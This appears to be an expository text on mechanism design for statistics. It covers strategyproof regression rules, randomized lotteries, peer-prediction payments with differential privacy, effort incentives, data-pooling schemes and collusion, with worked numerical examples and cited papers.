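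If the managers were strategic, least squares would not produce the result in the top row. The manager of the large store could ask for 11.1 and get exactly 10. Since the small stores can't ask for less than zero, the chain would ship 1 per unit of area, as under the weighted rule. In general, Hossain and Shah show that when reports are limited to a range, least squares and ridge regression each have one equilibrium outcome, and that some strategyproof rule gives the same outcome with honest reports. But for a broad group of these methods, the squared error in equilibrium can be larger than that of least squares with honest reports by an arbitrarily large factor.

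The bound of d + 1 comes from splitting the error into two parts. One is the least-squares error, which no choice of coefficients can remove, and the other depends on the coefficients. The weighted absolute error is at least the square root of this second part, and at the least-squares solution it is at most √d times the square root of the least-squares error. Since the new rule minimizes the weighted absolute error, its second part is at most d times the least-squares error.

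The ratio is much smaller in ordinary data. By a rough calculation, with 200 users, four coefficients and normal noise, minimizing absolute error raises the fit's total squared error by about 1%, compared with a worst case of 400% for the weighted rule. The increase is small because most of the total is noise that neither method can fit.

### Lotteries

A statistician who picks a rule at random can sometimes do much better. To estimate a single number, he can flip a coin and use the mean if it comes up heads, or a randomly chosen user's report if it comes up tails. A user who exaggerates by δ moves the mean toward her value by at most δ/n. But if the coin comes up tails, he has a 1/n chance of picking her report, which is now wrong by δ. If she cares about absolute error, her expected loss from the random pick equals the most she can gain from the mean, so she can't do better on average than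 by being honest. The expected total squared error is 1.5 times the minimum, compared with up to 2 times for the median.

Huang and colleagues extend this to regression. The statistician randomly draws about half as many users as there are coefficients, favoring groups of users with different traits. The rule fits their reports exactly and uses least squares to determine the rest of the fit. The ratio is 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d rounded up, and no rule with this kind of truthfulness can guarantee a lower ratio.

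| Coefficients | No lottery | Lottery, users care about absolute error | Lottery, users care about squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 | 11 |

The last column shows that the advantage disappears if users care about squared error, as they did in Eliaz and Spiegler's model. A small exaggeration then barely hurts a user if the statistician picks her report, because the square of a small error is tiny, but it noticeably reduces her larger error if the statistician uses the mean. The lottery for a single number is therefore no longer truthful, and Huang and colleagues prove that no other lottery can guarantee a ratio below d + 1. To use the lottery, a statistician has to know how much users mind errors of different sizes, whereas the weighted rule works for any single-peaked preferences.

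### Several numbers at once

A group may have to agree on several numbers, such as the location of a clinic on a map. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is strategyproof if users care about straight-line distance. Gravin and Jia showed in 2025 that this rule's total distance is never more than about 1.55 times the minimum, however many coordinates there are. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) proved that with at least three users, no strategyproof rule that treats them alike has a better worst case. These results concern total distance, not squared error.

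The loss can be much larger when users give more complicated feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies people whose judgments train an AI system, and who may misreport them to steer it toward their own preferences. It shows that with k such people, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total benefit. It also proposes a median-based method that is approximately truthful, and the possible gain from lying shrinks as the data grow.

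## Paying users so that honest data is an equilibrium

Strategyproof rules obtain honest reports by sacrificing accuracy. A statistician with a budget can instead keep an accurate estimator and pay users so that honesty is their best choice. He usually can't check a report against the truth, but he can compare it with what the other users' reports predict. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced this idea, called peer prediction, in 2005.

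### Comparing each report with everyone else's

Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2015), in *Truthful Linear Regression*, apply peer prediction to regression. As in the previous section, the statistician knows each user's traits but not her outcome. This time, though, she doesn't mind what the fitted rule predicts for her. She cares about her payment and, later on, her privacy. The scheme has four steps:

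1. The statistician collects the reports and fits least squares to all of them. This is the estimate he will use.
2. For each user, he fits least squares again without her report and predicts her outcome from her traits. Call this prediction p.
3. He makes another prediction for the same traits, using only her own report and a prior about the effects that he and the users share. Call it q.
4. He pays her a − b(p − 2pq + q²), where a and b are positive amounts that he announces in advance.

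The payment is easier to understand in the form

a − b(q − p)² − b × p(1 − p).

Her report has no effect on p, so she can only try to bring q close to p. She doesn't know p, but the payment is linear in p, so only its average matters to her. If the others are honest, least squares is right on average, so the value she expects for p is the best prediction she could make from the shared prior and her true outcome. An honest report makes q equal to that prediction, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium.

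Suppose a clinic asks its warfarin patients what share of their doses they missed last month. Before seeing any answers, everyone guesses that patients with certain traits missed 20% on average. One patient's answer should move that guess a quarter of the way toward the answer, so a patient who missed 60% expects an average of 30%. The clinic sets both a and b at $10.

| She reports | q | Expected payment | Expected payment if q were simply her report |
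|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | $7.68 | $7.00 |
| 30% | 0.225 | $7.84 | $7.90 |
| 60% (the truth) | 0.30 | $7.90 | $7.00 |
| 100% | 0.40 | $7.80 | $3.00 |

The last column shows why the statistician doesn't compare her report directly with the others' data. If he did, she would report 30%, which is what she expects of other patients. The actual formula makes that adjustment for her, so she has no reason to make it herself.

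The scheme doesn't reduce accuracy, because the statistician ends up with least squares on honest data. Cummings and colleagues point out that if he shrinks a and b in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of users, the total payment goes to zero as n grows. But with 1,000 patients, the $10 in the example becomes a thousandth of a cent, which could sway only a patient who didn't mind at all admitting that she skips her medicine.

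### When honesty costs privacy

Cummings and colleagues model users who care about privacy using differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published results. Changing one user's data may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. A user's privacy cost is at most cε², where c is higher for people who care more about privacy. Her payment must depend noticeably on her report to reward honesty, so only she and the statistician see it.

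Least squares can't meet such a limit, because one user's data can move the estimates by any amount. Ridge regression limits each user's influence, so the statistician uses it instead. He divides the users at random into two groups, runs ridge regression on each group and on everyone, and adds random noise to all three estimates. He publishes the noisy estimate from everyone's data, and sets each user's payment by comparing her report with the noisy estimate from the other group.

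The noise averages zero, so it doesn't change which report is best. But the ridge penalty biases p, and a user gains by adjusting her report slightly to match, so honesty is only approximately an equilibrium. The scheme also allows for a few users who value privacy so much that they lie anyway.

For the error, the incentive to lie and the total payment all to vanish as n grows, several conditions must hold:

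- The ridge penalty must grow more slowly than n, so that its bias disappears, but fast enough to limit the damage from the users who lie.
- ε must fall, so that privacy costs little, but more slowly than the penalty grows, because the noise is proportional to 1/(penalty × ε).
- Each payment must cover the user's privacy cost and still shrink faster than 1/n.
- Users with a very high c must be rare.

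The theorem's conditions hold, for example, with a penalty of n^(7/8) and an ε of n^(−3/4). Ignoring constants, the squared error, the share of users who may lie and the total payment are all at most n^(−1/4). With 100 times as many users, the bound on the error falls by a factor of about 3, whereas without privacy costs the error would fall by a factor of 100. Protecting privacy therefore brings back some of the accuracy loss that payments were meant to avoid.

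Under this choice, the guarantee of honesty also rules out nothing when n is large. It limits a user's gain from lying to at most about n^(−5/4), but b is only n^(−3/2), so the permitted gain exceeds anything she could win or lose through her payment. The statistician can fix this by paying more. With an error bound of n^(−1/5), for example, he could let b fall like n^(−1.1). The possible gain from lying would then shrink faster than b, and the total payment would still go to zero, though only like n^(−0.1).

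None of these totals include a fixed cost per person. If sending each payment costs ten cents, the total grows with the number of users.

In *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* (2024), Zhu, Manseur and colleagues extend the scheme to cases with more traits than users, where only a few traits matter. They need an estimator with an explicit formula, which Lasso lacks, so they compute something close to least squares and then move every estimate toward zero by a fixed amount. They add the privacy noise to the averages that go into the formula rather than to the finished estimates, which would need far too much noise with so many traits.

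Honesty is again an approximate equilibrium, and the statistician again pays users, so he has to trade accuracy against money. If ε falls like n^(−0.4), the squared error and the total payment both fall like n^(−0.2), ignoring logarithms. If ε falls more slowly, the error can shrink at a rate close to n^(−1/3), but the total payment then hardly shrinks. The theorem also requires almost perfect honesty. In this example, the share of users who may lie is n^(−1.2), which for large n means less than one person. Zhu and colleagues can require this because they assume that very high privacy costs are exponentially rare.

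### Paying for effort

Some users have to work to produce good data. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, suppose that each worker can make her measurement more precise by spending more effort, which the statistician can't see. He pays her

c − d × (her measurement − the prediction from everyone else's data)².

Suppose three technicians measure the same quantity, and effort worth e dollars gives a measurement with variance 36/e. The statistician wants each to spend $6, so he sets c at $15 and d at $1. For any one technician, if the other two each spend $6, the average of their measurements has a variance of 3.

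| Her effort | Variance of her measurement | Expected squared gap | Expected payment | Payment minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 9 | 12 | $3 | −$1 |
| $6 | 6 | 9 | $6 | $0 |
| $9 | 4 | 7 | $8 | −$1 |

If the other two are lazy, the expected gap grows and she earns less, but $6 is still her best choice. The right effort is a dominant strategy, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium. The statistician pays no more on average than the effort is worth, and his combined cost of error and payments is as low as if he could set everyone's effort himself.

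This result depends on technicians choosing only their effort, not the number they report. A technician who had some idea of the answer beforehand would move her report toward what she expected the others to report, as in the last column of the clinic's table. The statistician must also know how effort affects precision. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that this relationship may be unknown or may not exist. And if the errors are normally distributed, an honest technician who spends $6 still owes the statistician money about one time in five.

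### Other people's data as the reward

Users who want data themselves may not need to be paid in money. In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* by Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), several parties want to estimate the mean of a normal distribution from costly measurements. Suppose there are 16 laboratories, the measurements have a standard deviation of 10, and each measurement costs 0.01 in the same units as squared error.

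| Arrangement | Measurements per lab | Squared error | Cost of data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab works alone | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All labs pool honest data | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| One lab contributes nothing, 15 pool | 0 (for that lab) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Pooling with the penalty below | 25 | Up to 0.75 | 0.25 | Up to 1 |

Simple pooling fails because each lab would rather let the others collect the data. Requiring 25 measurements from each lab doesn't help, since a lab can invent them. Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy instead give each lab a small part of the others' data unchanged and add noise to the rest. They add more noise the further the average of the lab's submission is from the average of the unchanged part. Collecting 25 measurements and reporting them honestly is then a Nash equilibrium, and the sum of the labs' errors and collection costs is at most twice the minimum.

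Nobody pays money here, so the labs again lose accuracy instead. Even an honest lab's average differs from the others' by chance, so it gets noisy data. According to the formula in the proof, the total approaches twice the minimum as the number of labs grows. The labs collect as much data as under ideal pooling, so their squared error must then be about three times as large. If the labs have to accept a finished estimate instead of data, the loss can be made arbitrarily small, because they can't improve on the estimate with their own calculations.

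### A market for data

*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) describes a scheme in which the buyers pay. A broker asks the contributor with the lowest cost per measurement to collect all the data except one measurement, which comes from the contributor with the next-lowest cost. The broker then reduces the payments to both contributors, and the buyers' prices, according to the squared gap between the two contributors' averages.

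Honest work is a Nash equilibrium. The total benefit falls short of the ideal only by the difference between the two contributors' costs of taking one measurement, and no scheme with an honest equilibrium can do better. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy also prove that honest work can't be a dominant strategy, because if the others collected nothing, a contributor could invent all her data undetected.

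But the contributors face large risks. Suppose the broker wants 101 measurements and the cheapest contributor can make them for $1 each. Her hundredth measurement barely changes her average, so she will collect it only if the penalty is steep. Under the payment formula, her penalty for the gap between the averages is $10,100 on average, with a standard deviation of about $14,300, and she gets a fixed $10,100 to compensate. She spends $100 on data and, leaving aside her share of the profits, owes the broker money nearly a third of the time. If two contributors with equal costs made 50 measurements each, the average penalty would be only $100.

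### Other equilibria

Suppose every patient in the clinic's survey claims to have missed no doses. Then p is 0, and each patient earns the most by making q as low as possible, which she does by making the same claim. Universal lying is therefore an equilibrium. It also pays better than honesty, since every patient earns $9.78, whereas no patient in the example can expect more than $8.73 when everyone is honest.

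This is a common problem with peer prediction. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that if the statistician doesn't know the users' prior, a large class of schemes can't pay more for honesty than for certain codes, such as everyone agreeing to swap "yes" and "no" in their reports. The labs that pool data could likewise all add 5 to their measurements and subtract it from their final estimates. That wouldn't harm them, but it would mislead anyone else who used the data.

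*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) gives conditions under which the statistician can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. It also cites a laboratory experiment in which people told the truth more often for a fixed fee than for peer-prediction payments. A fixed fee rewards neither honesty nor lying, and many people dislike lying.

If the statistician has some data he knows to be correct, he can compare reports with that data instead, so users gain nothing by coordinating on a lie. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) describes such schemes.

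### Different beliefs

The clinic calculates q from a prior that it assumes its patients share. Suppose the patient who missed 60% of her doses had expected the average to be 30%, not 20%. She now expects 37.5%, and she has to report 90% to bring q to that level. A 10-point difference in priors therefore leads her to overstate her missed doses by 30 points. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that a related scheme stays approximately truthful when beliefs differ, provided there are many participants and their beliefs come from the same distribution.

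Users must also agree on the kind of data they have. Comparing averages works for normal data, but Clinton and colleagues found that with yes-or-no data it could reward a user for adding invented answers. In their scheme, the statistician picks a data point from the other users and uses one user's submission to forecast what share of the others' remaining data lies below it. That user earns less if the forecast is poor. Honesty is an exact Nash equilibrium if the prior is known, and an approximate one if not. In a test with text, a user who added 500 sentences from a small language model to her 500 real ones raised her average penalty from 0.0003 to 0.0011.

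### Collusion

A group of users can gain by agreeing on their answers even if everyone else is honest. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han et al., 2025) shows that groups below a certain size can't profit this way. In one example, 100 people each see a "high" or "low" signal, and two-thirds of signals are high. If 28 people agree always to report "high", each earns more on average than they would by being honest, but if only 27 do so, they earn less.

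When reports are numbers, a group of users can each add the same amount to their reports. In *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026), a group that does this pays a penalty if it leaves anyone out, but the penalty shrinks as the group grows. If everyone takes part, the shift costs them nothing and the statistician can't detect it. A smaller group may still accept the penalty if its members benefit enough from a distorted estimate.

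### Platforms that can't pay

A music service receives so many clicks that it could pay only a tiny amount for each, and processing the payments might cost more than the payments. If accounts are free, one person can also open several and make their reports agree. The service could instead reward people with better recommendations, as in the data pool, but honest listeners with unusual tastes would then get worse recommendations.

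A clinic could more easily pay its patients. Cummings and colleagues describe a version of their payment for yes-or-no answers, which could cover smoking. This version works only while the clinic and its patients are unsure how common smoking is, because then one patient's answer changes the prediction for the others. Once everyone knows the share of smokers, q is the same whatever a patient says, and the payment gives her no reason to tell the truth.
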